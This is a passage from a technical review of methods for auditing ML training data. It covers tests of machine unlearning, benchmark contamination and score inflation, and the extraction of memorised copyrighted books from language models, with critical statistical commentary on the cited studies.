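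Zhang and colleagues argue mathematically in an appendix that HSIC should be above zero for trained sets and zero for untrained ones. Their argument treats one image from each half as independent draws, which makes every term cancel for an untrained set. For a trained set, it keeps a term that comes from the set's own effect on the parameters. But that effect is fixed once training has ended, so treating the images as independent cancels this term too, and the argument, applied consistently, gives zero for both.

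Spread could still explain why the test works. Unseen images tend to lie closer to class boundaries, as in the original dataset inference, so their activations are probably less spread out. Consistent with this, SDE's values were higher for trained sets. Computing the average similarities directly would take one pass over each half, and comparing the results with SDE's would show whether the shuffling adds anything.

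Spread depends on what is in a set as well as on training. A thousand pictures of cats are more alike than a thousand pictures of assorted animals, whether or not the model trained on them. SDE therefore needs reference sets that are exchangeable with the suspect set. In one of the paper's settings, which used an early layer, the randomly chosen trained reference did not score significantly above the untrained one, which left nothing to compare the suspect set with.

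### Two hundred shuffles of one set

Zhang and colleagues also used the shuffled values in a significance test. They compared a trained and an untrained set with a Mann–Whitney test, which checks whether values in one group tend to be higher than in another. The p-value was 4.73 × 10⁻¹¹ for a trained model and 0.08 for a model with random parameters.

The shuffles are independent only once the images and the split are fixed. They don't measure how much the result would vary with other images, so a tiny p-value shows only that these two sets differ in spread, which any two sets do slightly. Suppose two untrained sets have average values half a standard deviation apart, measured against the variation between shuffles. The p-value would typically be about 0.01 with 50 shuffles of each set and about one in a million with 200, even though the checker has no new data.

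The same problem affects an experiment meant to support the dependence explanation. Zhang and colleagues trained a small network on 10,000 artificial data points in fixed groups of 64, with one group per training step. A set of points from the same group had higher values than a set drawn from different groups, with a p-value of 2 × 10⁻⁵⁴. This compares only two sets, and repeating it with many groups would be much more convincing.

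A checker could get a valid p-value from an ordinary permutation test by shuffling items between the suspect set and an exchangeable untrained set and recomputing the difference in spread after each shuffle. *Consistency of permutation tests for HSIC and dHSIC* (2020) proves that the original HSIC test also keeps its false-positive rate at or below the chosen level for any number of shuffles, but that test breaks up real pairs instead of moving items between sets.

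### Checks that need other models

U-LiRA, which Hayes and colleagues adapted from LiRA, is the strongest check on single items. It compares models that never trained on an item with models that trained on it and then unlearned it, so its accuracy would be 50% after perfect unlearning. On CIFAR-10, an attack that used one rule for all images was less than 55% accurate against the two best unlearning methods, while U-LiRA's advantage over guessing was two to three times as large. The experiment required 10,240 unlearned models, whereas SDE took about 22 seconds to test 100 sets of 1,000 images, not counting the time to run the model on them. U-LiRA can also detect a failure that SDE could miss. When Hayes and colleagues made PaLM 2, a Google language model, unlearn random strings, the strings were hardest to detect after two passes. Further passes made them easy to detect again because they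 became far less probable than unseen strings. SDE checks only which reference a set is nearer to, so it would count a set that had overshot the untrained reference as forgotten.

It is hard to check unlearning by comparing an unlearned model with a retrained one. Ribero, Schrab and Gretton (2026), in *Regularized f-Divergence Kernel Tests*, removed ten images from CIFAR-10 and tested whether the unlearned and retrained models' outputs had the same distribution. Most of their tests for an exact match also rejected models that had been retrained without those images but with a different batch size or half as many training steps. Ribero (2026), in *New framework for auditing machine unlearning*, adds that methods that only adjust a finished model can't fully reproduce retraining, so a test for any difference can always find one.

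Ribero and colleagues therefore test whether the unlearned model is closer to the retrained model or to the original. Both honestly retrained models passed, and simple versions of three unlearning methods failed. The test has a stated significance level, but its requirement is weak, since a method that removed a little over half of the difference could pass. Random labels also passed, but this only weakly supports SDE's verdict on the method, because a model can do well on both tests by being nearer to the untrained side, and neither test measures how much it still remembers.

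### What nobody has shown for language models

Zhang and colleagues tested SDE only on image models. Besides the classifiers, they tested an image generator from which they had removed half of the training data. F1 was about 0.8 with the default σ.

The results during training suggest that SDE's signal would be much weaker for language-model pre-training data. The ResNet-18 classifiers for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 trained for 100 passes over their data. After ten passes, F1 was 0.69 and 0.59 respectively, little better than guessing, and it reached 0.95 and 1.00 only after 80. Developers repeat most pre-training text far fewer times than that. Fine-tuning a language model on a small set for many passes is closer to the conditions in which SDE worked.

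Spread is also harder to interpret for text. A language model produces activations for every token, so the auditor has to choose one token or take an average, and the length of a passage could affect the result. Benchmark questions written from a template would have similar activations even before training, and passages by one novelist might too. The auditor needs the model's weights and a comparable set that the developer certainly trained on. For a novelist, that would mean similar novels known to be in the training data.

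Hayes and colleagues tested unlearning on single texts. They fine-tuned PaLM 2 on invented private facts and false answers, then tried to make it unlearn them, but the U-LiRA attack's accuracy stayed at 80% or more. In *Textual Unlearning Gives a False Sense of Unlearning*, Du, Wang and colleagues could also still detect unlearned texts, using a stricter version of the attack.

Pythia would suit a test of SDE on text, because the random division of the Pile supplies both reference sets. An auditor could compare the spread of activations for training and validation documents from the same source, then repeat the comparison on a model that never trained on the Pile. If activations were no more spread out for the training documents than for the validation documents, SDE would have no signal to detect.

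## Benchmark leakage

A benchmark auditor may want to know whether a model trained on any of the benchmark's questions, which ones it trained on, and whether this raised its score. These need different tests, because training on a benchmark doesn't always raise a model's score, and the score can be inflated even if the model trained on none of the questions.

| Question | Tests that address it | What a positive result leaves open |
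|---|---|---|
| Did the model train on any of the questions? | Order test, planted answers, pooled membership scores | Which questions, and whether the score rose |
| Which ones? | Completion tests, membership scores for single questions | Whether the text came from the benchmark or a copy elsewhere, and whether the score rose |
| Did the score rise? | Comparison with new or reworded questions | Whether training on the questions was the cause |

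In *Does Data Contamination Detection Work (Well) for LLMs?*, Fu, Uzuner and colleagues (2025) reviewed 50 papers on detecting contamination and found that most methods target single items. They call a dataset partially contaminated if the model trained on at least one item and fully contaminated if it trained on all of them. A positive set-level test establishes only partial contamination. Researchers can rarely inspect the training data directly. In October 2024, none of the top ten models on the leaderboard that Fu, Uzuner and colleagues checked had publicly disclosed training data.

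### Completing a question from its opening

Many researchers test whether a question leaked by giving the model the first part and checking whether it writes the rest. The test needs only generated text, and a word-for-word match is easy to explain to a non-specialist. But a model may also complete a question it never saw if the ending is easy to guess.

Anand (2026), in *How Much Is Left Matters*, measured how often this happens in seven open models. The benchmark was MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. For comparison, Anand used 60 problems from the 2025 and 2026 editions of AIME, an American mathematics contest. The 2026 problems are newer than all seven models. The procedure was:

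1. Give the model the first 40%, 60% or 80% of a problem's words as plain text.
2. Let it continue, always taking the most probable next token.
3. Flag the problem if the continuation starts with the exact remaining text. A looser rule flags it if the two texts have a ROUGE-L score of at least 0.75. ROUGE-L is based on the longest sequence of words that both texts contain in the same order, with gaps allowed, and is 1 for identical texts.

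Under the looser rule, the share of MATH-500 problems flagged at a 60% cut depended heavily on how many words were left to complete:

| Model | All problems | 8 words or fewer left | 25 words or more left | Flags specific to the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 22.6% | 31.5% | 5.5% | 11.4% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 14.6% | 20.2% | 3.6% | 5.8% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 9.8% | 15.7% | 0% | 1.6% |
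| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 9.4% | 17.4% | 0% | 1.4% |
| Olmo-3-7B-Instruct | 8.0% | 11.8% | 0% | 1.6% |

Between half and three-quarters of each model's flags came from problems with eight or fewer words left after truncation. Removing 60% of the text leaves eight or fewer words in 36% of MATH-500 problems, and removing 80% does so in 73%.

On the AIME problems, exact matching flagged nothing at a 40% or 60% cut. At an 80% cut, it flagged 8.6% of all model–problem pairs and 6.2% of pairs with the 2026 problems, which no model could have trained on. AIME problems often end with a short request such as "Find m+n", which may be all that remains after an 80% cut. The looser rule flagged 2.1% of pairs at a 60% cut and 13.1% at 80%.

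Finding no flags at the 60% cut is weaker evidence than Anand's upper limit of 0.9% for the true rate implies. That limit treats all 420 pairs as independent, but there are only 60 problems, and an ending that is easy for one model to guess is probably easy for the others. Zero flags on 60 independent problems would be compatible with a rate of up to about 6%. AIME problems also tend to be longer than MATH-500 problems, so a 60% cut usually leaves more to guess.

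Stock phrases explain some of the false flags. For example, "Express your answer as a common fraction" occurs 6,519 times in OLMo 2's training corpus. But stock phrases accounted for only 21% of the flags when Anand compared each continuation with the endings of other problems of similar length. In most of the rest, the opening of the problem seems to have determined the ending, as when the last words restate a quantity the problem has already defined.

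Anand therefore used other models as a control. A flag counts as specific to a model if its ROUGE-L is at least 0.75 and the median for models from other families is below 0.5. This removed most flags for every model except Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which kept flags on 9.8% to 12.0% of MATH-500 at all three cuts. The control also removes problems that several families have memorised. For a popular benchmark that many developers may have trained on, it identifies the model with the most unusual recall and could miss a leak that all the models share.

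The test can also miss a leak that a model inherited from the model it was fine-tuned from. Mingqi Wu and colleagues had earlier found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B, given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, completed 54.6% of the problems exactly. DeepSeek fine-tuned that model to make R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which completes only 2.6% exactly. The fine-tuned model may have kept some of the benefit of the leak while losing the ability to reproduce the problems, though Anand did not test whether its score was inflated.

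An auditor who wants to identify specific leaked questions should follow Anand's advice to cut each question no later than 60% of the way through, leave at least 15 words for the model to complete, prefer exact matches, and run the same test on newer questions in the same style. Even then, a match can come from a near-copy of the question, as Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues found when models completed passages that the researchers had deleted from the training data.

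### Comparing the score with new questions

Someone choosing between models may care only whether the scores are trustworthy, not which questions leaked. *ConStat* (Dekoninck, Müller and Vechev, 2024) defines contamination by its effect on scores. Under this definition, a model is contaminated if it does better on the original benchmark than its performance on a similar one would predict, whatever the reason.

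Simply subtracting one score from the other would confuse inflation with a difference in difficulty. ConStat corrects for this with a group of reference models:

1. Test the reference models on both the original benchmark and the similar one.
2. Match scores by rank. If 40% beats half of the reference models on the similar benchmark and 55% beats half of them on the original, then 40% on one corresponds to 55% on the other. A smooth curve, H, joins these pairs.
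3. Use the curve to predict the suspect model's score on the original benchmark, and subtract:

δ = score on the original − H(score on the similar benchmark)

4. Repeat the calculation many times with randomly resampled questions and reference models, to get a p-value and a margin of error for δ.

In their illustration, a model scores 60% on the similar benchmark, which predicts 37% on the original. The model actually scores 72% on the original, so δ is 35 points.

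The kind of inflation the test can find depends on the choice of similar benchmark. Rewording the original questions shows whether the model depends on their exact wording. New questions of the same type show whether it does better on the published ones. A different benchmark for the same skill is the broadest comparison and the hardest to interpret. Phi-2, a small Microsoft model, scored 36 points higher on the GSM8K arithmetic problems than predicted from its score on another set, MathQA. Dekoninck and colleagues suspect that the format caused the gap, since GSM8K lets a model write out its reasoning and their MathQA test required an immediate answer.

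ConStat detected 60 of 61 usable models that had been fine-tuned on benchmark questions or rewordings of them, using new questions written by GPT-4 Turbo as the comparison. The best test based on membership scores detected 43, even with a threshold tuned on questions known to be clean. ConStat's estimates of score inflation closely tracked the true gap between scores on the half of each benchmark used in training and the half left out. Because all 61 models had trained on the benchmark, this result measures power but gives little information about how often the test would flag a clean model.

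On public models, the same comparison gave an inflation of 8 points for Mistral 7B on GSM8K and nearly 7 points for Llama 3 70B on a set of science questions. It also gave about 9 points on GSM8K for each of the top three 7-billion-parameter models on a popular leaderboard. Many of the thousands of models on that leaderboard were made by merging other models and keeping whichever combination scored best, which can inflate a score without any training on the questions. A positive result therefore doesn't show that a model was trained on the benchmark, and it shouldn't be the basis for accusing a developer of doing so.

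GSM1k, a set of problems written to match GSM8K, allows a direct comparison of a model's scores on the two sets without reference models. Dekoninck and colleagues object that it came without a statistical test and that slight differences between the sets might explain part of the score gaps. The benchmark auditor could avoid the second problem by holding back a random share of the questions before publication, as *Excess Separability* recommends.

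Such a comparison still has limited power. With 1,000 published and 1,000 private questions and a clean accuracy of 80%, the gap must be about 4.4 points for the test to detect inflation 80% of the time at a 5% false-positive rate. If 100 of the published questions leaked and the model answers all of them correctly, its score rises by only 2 points. On a harder benchmark where a clean model would score 20%, the same leak could add 8 points, which the auditor would almost certainly detect. On a safety benchmark where most models already score above 90%, leakage can raise scores very little, so it is hard to detect with this test.

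### Item tests and set tests on the same benchmarks

Xu, Wu and Ryu (2026), in *Measuring Pretraining Contamination in Public Medical Vision–Language Benchmarks*, ran item-level and set-level tests side by side on models that answer questions about medical images. The item-level test computed a Min-K%++ score for each question and flagged a model if more than 5% of its scores exceeded the median of the other models' scores by over 100. The set-level test was a version of Oren and colleagues' order test. On SLAKE-En, a benchmark of 1,061 questions, the two pointed to different models:

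| Model | Questions over the item-level threshold | p-value from the order test |
|---|---|---|
| CheXagent | 24% | 0.87 |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 24% | 0.44 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 0% | 0.0005 |
| InternVL3 | 0% | 0.67 |

CheXagent and LLaVA-OneVision also had the same 25 questions at the top of their rankings, but this is weak evidence that both had trained on them, because a model with no documented training on medical questions had the same top 25. That model was BLIP-2, a general-purpose model from 2023 that Xu and colleagues later added to the group. BLIP-2 also exceeded the threshold on 20% of questions, slightly more than CheXagent and LLaVA-OneVision did in the enlarged group.

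The comparison with other models caused this. Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL3 gave unusually low scores across the whole benchmark and pulled the median down, so every other model looked suspicious on easy questions. The large gaps all came from questions with short, fixed answers such as "yes" or "no". Anand's control also relies on other models, but it tests whether they can complete the same text instead of subtracting their raw scores, so it should be less prone to this problem.

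BLIP-2's result also overturned one finding of the order test. LLaVA-OneVision had a p-value of 0.002 on PathVQA, a set of pathology questions, but BLIP-2's was 0.0016. Both values are probably low because the PathVQA file groups questions by source image. On another collection, OmniMedVQA, the order test flagged all five medical and general models but not BLIP-2, while the item-level test flagged none.

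Xu and colleagues treat the OmniMedVQA results and the Qwen2.5-VL result on SLAKE-En as signs of real exposure, but these are less secure than they seem. In the original order test, the model reads the questions in sequence, so a memorized question can make the next one more probable. Xu and colleagues instead saved one log-likelihood per question, which let them compute new p-values without rerunning the model. A statistic built from these fixed scores can depend only on the order of easy and hard questions in the file, which the benchmark's creators chose.

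The results that count as clean also suggest that the published order is not random. BLIP-2's p-value on OmniMedVQA was 1.000, meaning that practically every one of 10,000 shuffled orders scored at least as high as the published one. For a file in random order, this would happen about once in 2,000 tests. The file's order apparently affects the scores even of a model that never trained on it, so BLIP-2 can't serve as a baseline for an exchangeable file.

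Xu and colleagues found no measurable inflation, though they looked only at images. For 247 of the SLAKE-En questions, the image had a very close match in a public collection of 1.85 million medical figures. These questions used 20 distinct images, and when the researchers inspected them, at least 19 of the matches showed a different patient. The models did not consistently give higher probability to the correct answers to these questions than to the correct answers to other questions.

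### How many copies it takes to raise a score

The most direct way to measure how much leakage inflates scores is to train models with and without the benchmark. *Evaluation data contamination in LLMs* (2024) notes that because this is expensive, most such experiments have been small or limited to fine-tuning, which poorly predicts the effect of a few copies scattered through a pre-training corpus.

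Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (*Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, 2026) trained models with 34 million to 344 million parameters from scratch. They added between 0 and 3,162 copies of the 5,000 test problems in MATH, the benchmark from which MATH-500 is drawn, to the training data. Scores stayed close to those of models trained without the test problems for up to ten copies, but jumped to nearly the maximum at around 100. When the researchers reworded the problems or changed the numbers, scores fell back to about zero, so the models had memorised the solutions without learning to solve the problems.

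These doses are very large for such small models. The test set has about 1.4 million tokens, so 100 copies make up about 2% of the training data for the largest model and about 20% for the smallest. The same 100 copies would be a far smaller share of the data for a model trained on trillions of tokens. But that model would also have many more parameters, and it might benefit from a solution that it could not reproduce in full.

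Contamination affected the loss at far fewer copies of the test set than it took to affect the score. With a single copy in the training data, almost every model had a lower loss on the test set than Schaeffer and colleagues estimate a clean model could reach with unlimited computing power. They see a possible conflict with the weak membership signals that Hayes and colleagues found. But Hayes and colleagues compared members with non-members of the same kind, whereas one copy of MATH also teaches a small model trained on web text what competition mathematics looks like. That would lower its loss even on MATH problems it had never seen. Measuring the loss on unseen MATH problems would show how much of the drop came from the particular test questions.

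Sampling temperature, which controls how random each token choice is, also affects the inflation. A long memorised solution breaks down if one random choice makes the model depart from it. Raising the temperature from 0 to 1 roughly halved the scores of models trained on ten copies or fewer, but cut those of heavily contaminated models by a factor of up to 40. An unusually steep drop could be an easily measured warning sign, though nobody has established what counts as unusual for a large model.

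### What later training hides and revives

Developers usually keep training a model long after it has seen a leaked question. In Schaeffer and colleagues' experiments, more fresh text diluted the effect of the copies. They note that *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* (2024) found the same for multiple-choice benchmarks. That study inserted exact copies of individual questions at random points in pre-training, so it doesn't cover reworded questions or post-training.

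Post-training can restore a score advantage from leaked test data that had faded during earlier training. In *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination*, Kocyigit and Yildirim (2026) continued training four models, with 0.5 billion to 4 billion parameters, on 25 billion tokens. They put five copies each of the GSM8K test and MBPP, a coding benchmark, in the first 2 billion tokens. Scores jumped when the models trained on the copies, then fell almost to the level of clean models, which were trained without them. They then trained both groups on the benchmarks' official practice problems, which contained no test questions. After this, the contaminated models again scored higher than the clean ones, in most cases by 2 to 4 points.

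Gaps of that size are not much larger than chance would produce. GSM8K has 1,319 test questions, so two equally good models can easily differ by 2 points. The error bars also leave out the variation between training runs. The main evidence is that the gaps go in the same direction for nearly all the models.

The advantage also depended on the kind of post-training. After supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate worked solutions, it appeared only on the leaked benchmarks. After reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for producing correct answers, a smaller advantage also appeared on similar benchmarks that had not leaked. Kocyigit and Yildirim suggest that the models had learned something useful from the test questions. ConStat would count that part of the gain as real ability if it used one of the similar benchmarks for comparison.

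Reinforcement learning can also hide a leak while leaving most of the score inflation in place. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on reasoning examples, with or without half the questions from six benchmarks. They then applied GRPO, a common reinforcement learning method that compares several of the model's answers to each problem and favours the better ones.

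| Training | Average score | AUC of the loss | AUC of LiRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean fine-tuning | 38.4% | – | – |
| Clean fine-tuning, then clean GRPO | 40.5% | – | – |
| Fine-tuning with leaked questions | 47.2% | 0.755 | 0.891 |
| Fine-tuning with leaked questions, then clean GRPO | 45.6% | 0.613 | 0.801 |

Wang and colleagues put the remaining inflation at 7.1 points by comparing the final model with one that had only clean fine-tuning. Comparing it with the clean model that also had GRPO is fairer and gives 5.0 points, down from 8.8 before GRPO. Some of the inflation went away, but the traces of contamination faded faster. After 156 steps of GRPO, detection based on loss and similar scores was close to guessing.

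Wang and colleagues trace this to clipping, which limits how much a single update can change a token's probability. They argue that clipping mostly discards the model's unusual correct answers, which are more common on questions it has not seen. Training then concentrates on typical answers and makes the model more confident on unseen questions, closing the gap with seen ones. When they removed clipping, the AUC of the loss fell by 2 points instead of 14. Many reinforcement-learning methods use clipping, so a developer could hide a leak without intending to.

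In their other experiment, which is more worrying for auditors, they took finished reasoning models and fine-tuned them on benchmark questions with written-out reasoning as the last step of training. One model's benchmark average rose from 48% to 60%, yet most tests did little better than chance at identifying which questions it had trained on. The auditor has the question and answer but not the reasoning text used in training. The models also became more confident on similar questions they had not trained on. This violates the assumption in Shihab and colleagues' calculations that training on some questions leaves the responses to others unchanged. If seen and unseen questions have the same average test score, pooling scores across questions won't help distinguish them.

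A clean result on the final model alone is weak evidence that nothing leaked. A benchmark auditor should also test the version from before post-training, if the developer has released it, and check for inflated benchmark scores in the version people use.

### Cleaning a benchmark for several models at once

When a benchmark has partly leaked, its maintainers may want to keep the questions that are still clean. Removing suspicious questions separately for each model would give each model a different test. *Provable Joint Decontamination for Benchmarking Multiple Large Language Models* (Liu, Zeng and Wei, 2026) selects a single set of questions and limits the expected share of it that any of the models trained on.

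Their method reverses the usual null hypothesis. It presumes that a question is contaminated and keeps it only if the evidence says otherwise. This requires a group of texts that every model is known to have trained on. For each question and each model, the p-value is

p = (1 + number of known members that look no more member-like than the question) / (1 + number of known members)

A small p-value means the question looks less familiar to the model than almost all of the known members. The maintainers take the largest p-value across the models. If at least one model trained on the question, that model's p-value is valid, so the largest is valid too, since it can't be smaller. They then apply the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which here limits the share of contaminated questions among those they keep.

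In a simulation with four models and a 10% limit on contamination, 37% of the questions that passed separately for every model were still contaminated. Using each question's largest p-value across the models is safe but keeps few questions, because a clean question has to look unfamiliar to every model. Liu and colleagues therefore use the questions with large p-values to estimate how the largest p-value is distributed for contaminated questions, and rescale the values accordingly. With 16 fine-tuned versions of Pythia-6.9B and a 10% limit, this raised the share of clean questions kept from 9% to 45% while contamination stayed under the limit. After rescaling, the guarantee on contamination is approximate and improves as the number of questions grows.

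The known members have to be exchangeable with the contaminated questions, which is a new form of the usual comparison-set problem. Liu and colleagues suggest using the public practice questions that developers routinely train on. Their experiments used fine-tuned models, which carry strong traces of the data they were tuned on. With scores as weak as those from ordinary pre-training, the basic method would keep almost no questions. With 99 known members, for example, the maintainers could keep some of 1,000 questions at a 10% limit only if at least 100 scored as less familiar than all 99 known members on every model.

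The guarantee covers only exact copies, so a model may have trained on a paraphrase of any question that remains. Because membership scores partly measure how predictable a text is, the method will tend to keep oddly worded questions. Even if the cleaned benchmark ranks models fairly, it may not measure quite the same thing as the original.

### What developers disclose

Developers have disclosed contamination unevenly. Among its reference models, ConStat flagged two from Meta and one from Mistral for doing better on published questions than on new ones. Dekoninck and colleagues found a developer's report of contamination for only one of the three, Meta's Llama 2, on the HellaSwag benchmark. According to Anand, the Allen Institute removed text that matched benchmarks from Olmo 3's mid-training and post-training data but not from its pre-training data.

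OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives a more detailed account. SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks. In each, a model must fix a real problem in open-source software, and the fix is then checked with hidden tests. OpenAI released the benchmark in August 2024 and stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026 for two reasons.

One problem was the quality of the tests. Engineers reviewed 138 tasks that an OpenAI model often failed and found serious faults in 59.4% of them. Some tests required a function name that was not in the task description. The faulty tasks make up about 16% of the benchmark, so a model that failed all of them could score at most about 84%, and the best published score was already 80.9%.

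The other reason was contamination. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models, its own GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash, for up to 15 turns about each task. All three reproduced the original fix or exact details of the description for some tasks. Some examples are stronger evidence than others. GPT-5.2 produced the right code for one task after a hint that nearly revealed the fix, and a good programmer might have written the same lines. Gemini received only a task's ID and returned the description and the exact fix, which is very hard to explain unless it was trained on them.

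The faulty tests gave OpenAI further evidence. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible, and in one of them its reasoning mentioned a parameter that the tests required but the task did not. Such a hidden requirement is much like a planted answer, because a model can hardly guess it. But nobody chose it at random, so the false-positive rate is unknown. The probing establishes that the models had seen some of the tasks or their solutions, but not how many points this added to their scores.

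OpenAI recommended another benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, where the same probing found fewer and milder cases of leakage and no model reproduced a complete fix. OpenAI later withdrew that recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, after estimating that about 30% of the tasks were broken. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, argues that every leaderboard should publish its leakage checks and audit results, along with a second score on any cleaner subset of the tasks.

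## Copyrighted collections

The novelist's auditor may have to show that a developer trained on the novels, how much of them it used, or that the finished model contains or will reproduce the text. The dozens of American lawsuits over language models divide in a similar way. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) explain in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* that some are about whether training is fair use, meaning limited copying that the law allows without permission, and others are about whether the model or its outputs are copies of the works.

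Dataset inference and the other set-level tests provide evidence about whether the developer used a collection. The amount used also matters, because American fair-use law considers the "amount and substantiality of the portion used". Łapacz, Pawlak and colleagues (2026) make this point in *Dataset Usage Inference without Shadow Models or Held-out Data*, where they estimate the fraction used. To show what a model contains or emits, the auditor needs extraction, which means getting the model to reproduce the text. Extraction is also the strongest evidence that a single text was used, since a model is very unlikely to reproduce a long, unusual passage that was not in its training data in any form.

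### Measuring extraction

The standard measurement takes 100 tokens from a book, gives the model the first 50 and checks whether it continues with the next 50 word for word. If the model always picks the most probable token, the answer is yes or no. Most services pick tokens partly at random, though, so a passage might come out once in three attempts or once in a thousand. Cooper and colleagues (2025) therefore calculate the probability of the whole ending:

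p = p(t₁) × p(t₂) × … × p(t₅₀)

Computing p, the probability that a model produces the full 50-token ending of a passage, takes one pass through the model and no sampling. If the model gave every token a probability of 90%, p would be only 0.5%. Cooper and colleagues count a passage as extracted if p is at least 0.1%, which requires about 87% per token.

The 100-token window moves forward ten characters at a time to cover a whole book, which gives about 27,000 overlapping passages for *The Great Gatsby*. A book's coverage is the share of its characters that fall inside at least one extracted ending.

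### Length and predictability

A word-for-word match is weak evidence if the ending was easy to guess. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) ran the same procedure on text the models could not have memorised, to measure how often models guess correctly. They took 5,000 passages from Wikipedia entries dated between January 2021 and December 2023, when OLMo 2's training data ends, and 5,000 from entries dated 2024. They gave the 32-billion-parameter model 50 tokens of each passage and checked whether it reproduced the next 10 or 50.

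| Length of ending | Members completed | False-positive rate set by non-members |
|---|---|---|
| 10 tokens | 7.54% | 1.84% |
| 50 tokens | 0.74% | 0.04% |

At 10 tokens, the false-positive rate is about a quarter of the apparent extraction rate. At 50 tokens, the apparent false positives all come from a single passage, which turned out to have been in the training data.

They turn this baseline into a test by using the p-value that Zhao, Qian and colleagues used to limit false discoveries. An ending counts as memorised only if its probability is higher than that of almost every non-member. The cut-off was 0.95 for 10-token endings and 0.0000089 for 50-token ones. Ordinary prediction so rarely produces 50 exact tokens that even a tiny probability is evidence of memorisation. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, members' endings counted as memorised more often than non-members', by 2.64 percentage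 points for 50-token endings and 1.06 for 10-token ones.

The two groups differ by date, which was the flaw in WikiMIA. If the 2024 entries are harder to predict because of new names and events, the false-positive rates in the table are too low. That could matter for the 10-token endings, but for the 50-token endings, the date difference would have to change the completion rate almost twentyfold to explain the gap.

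The same kind of control can show that a procedure is flawed. Some researchers search for any prompt shorter than the target text that makes a model produce it, and count success as memorisation. Cooper and colleagues (2026) found such a prompt for Llama 2 13B and a famous line by the hockey player Wayne Gretzky. They also found one for a remark that the model could not have memorised, because the basketball player Jalen Brunson made it in the 2026 NBA Finals, years after the model was trained.

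Plaintiffs have already wanted to rely on a disputed measurement from *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026), which reports that, after fine-tuning, three leading models could reproduce up to 85–90% of some books that were not in the fine-tuning data. Cooper (2026) argues in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* that this measurement is invalid. It pooled 100 outputs per excerpt and counted any run of five or more words that matched anywhere in the book, whereas the field's usual minimum is 50 tokens, or about 37 words. The prompts were also detailed summaries of the excerpts, so a model could reassemble short phrases from words in the prompt.

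For 24 of the 243 book-model pairs, the reported coverage was between 20% and 51%, though no single output matched its excerpt for more than 20 words. The paper includes no test on books published after the models were trained, which would have shown how much coverage arises without memorisation. Cooper accepts that the longest matches, which run to hundreds of words, are real extraction. Cooper published the critique after prospective plaintiffs asked about citing the paper in court.

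### Famous books and ordinary ones

Cooper and colleagues (2025) tested 200 books on 14 models with public weights. The books came from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000 titles that Meta is known to have used for its Llama models. Llama 3.1 70B had memorised only about 0.6% of randomly chosen Books3 passages, but its coverage of the first Harry Potter book was 96.3%. The gap between books remains when a passage must be easier to extract to count:

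| Model | Book | p at least 1% | p at least 10% | p at least 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 90.9% | 75.4% | 43.3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.4% | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 25.5% | 15.0% | 4.4% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.3% | 0.1% | 0.1% |

Llama 3.1 70B generated nearly the whole Harry Potter book starting from the words "Mr. and Mrs. D". The result scored 0.992 on a similarity measure where 1 is a perfect match. Like *Sandman Slim*, most of the 200 books had almost no extractable text in any model.

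Meta trained Llama on Books3, which contains *Sandman Slim*, a novel by Richard Kadrey, the lead plaintiff in a suit against Meta. An auditor relying on extraction would still have found almost none of the novel, so failing to extract a book is no evidence that the developer left it out of the training data. The result also depends on how much of the book the auditor supplies. Coverage of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* in Llama 3.1 70B was about 12.5% with 50-token prompts from the book and nearly 80% with 800-token prompts.

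Two controls support the positive results. Microsoft did not train Phi 4 on whole copyrighted books, and the model could reproduce only four short passages from Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power*. These were widely copied quotations, including verses from the King James Bible and part of a speech by Barack Obama. In a novel published in 2025, after Llama 3.1 was trained, only the copyright notice and popular quotations came near the threshold, and every other ending had a probability below 10⁻¹⁵.

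### Text a model holds but will not produce

Those tiny probabilities suggest that a threshold of 0.1% misses a lot of memorised text. Cooper and colleagues (2026) set a lower threshold for each book. They scored a book by the same author that was published after Llama 3.1's training, and used the highest probability in it as the threshold. For *The Hunger Games*, the newer book was *Sunrise on the Reaping*. They first removed passages in the newer books that quoted older works, such as Edgar Allan Poe's "The Raven". The thresholds fell between 10⁻²⁷ and 10⁻²¹. With these thresholds, Llama 3.1 70B had memorised 31.3% of Coates's book, 53.3% of *The Hunger Games* and 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*.

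These thresholds have no stated false-positive rate, because each rests on one comparison book. If two unseen books by an author were exchangeable, the older one would contain the highest-scoring passage half the time. One or two passages above the threshold are therefore not evidence of training, and a fourth book, *Killer Instinct*, had only one. Chance can't explain coverage of 68.5% in the same way. However, the researchers did not remove quotations from the older books, so the figure for Coates's book must include passages from the Bible and the Obama speech.

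A passage with a probability of p appears at least once in n attempts with probability

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a passage has p = 10⁻²¹, a 95% chance of seeing it takes about 3 × 10²¹ attempts, which at a thousand per second would last nearly seven times the age of the universe. With a limit of 100,000 attempts per passage, only 12.3% of *The Da Vinci Code* could be extracted word for word, or 18.7% if up to five tokens could differ. A claimant would cite the 68.5% to argue that the model is a copy, but would have to use the smaller figures to argue that users can get the book from it.

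### Commercial models

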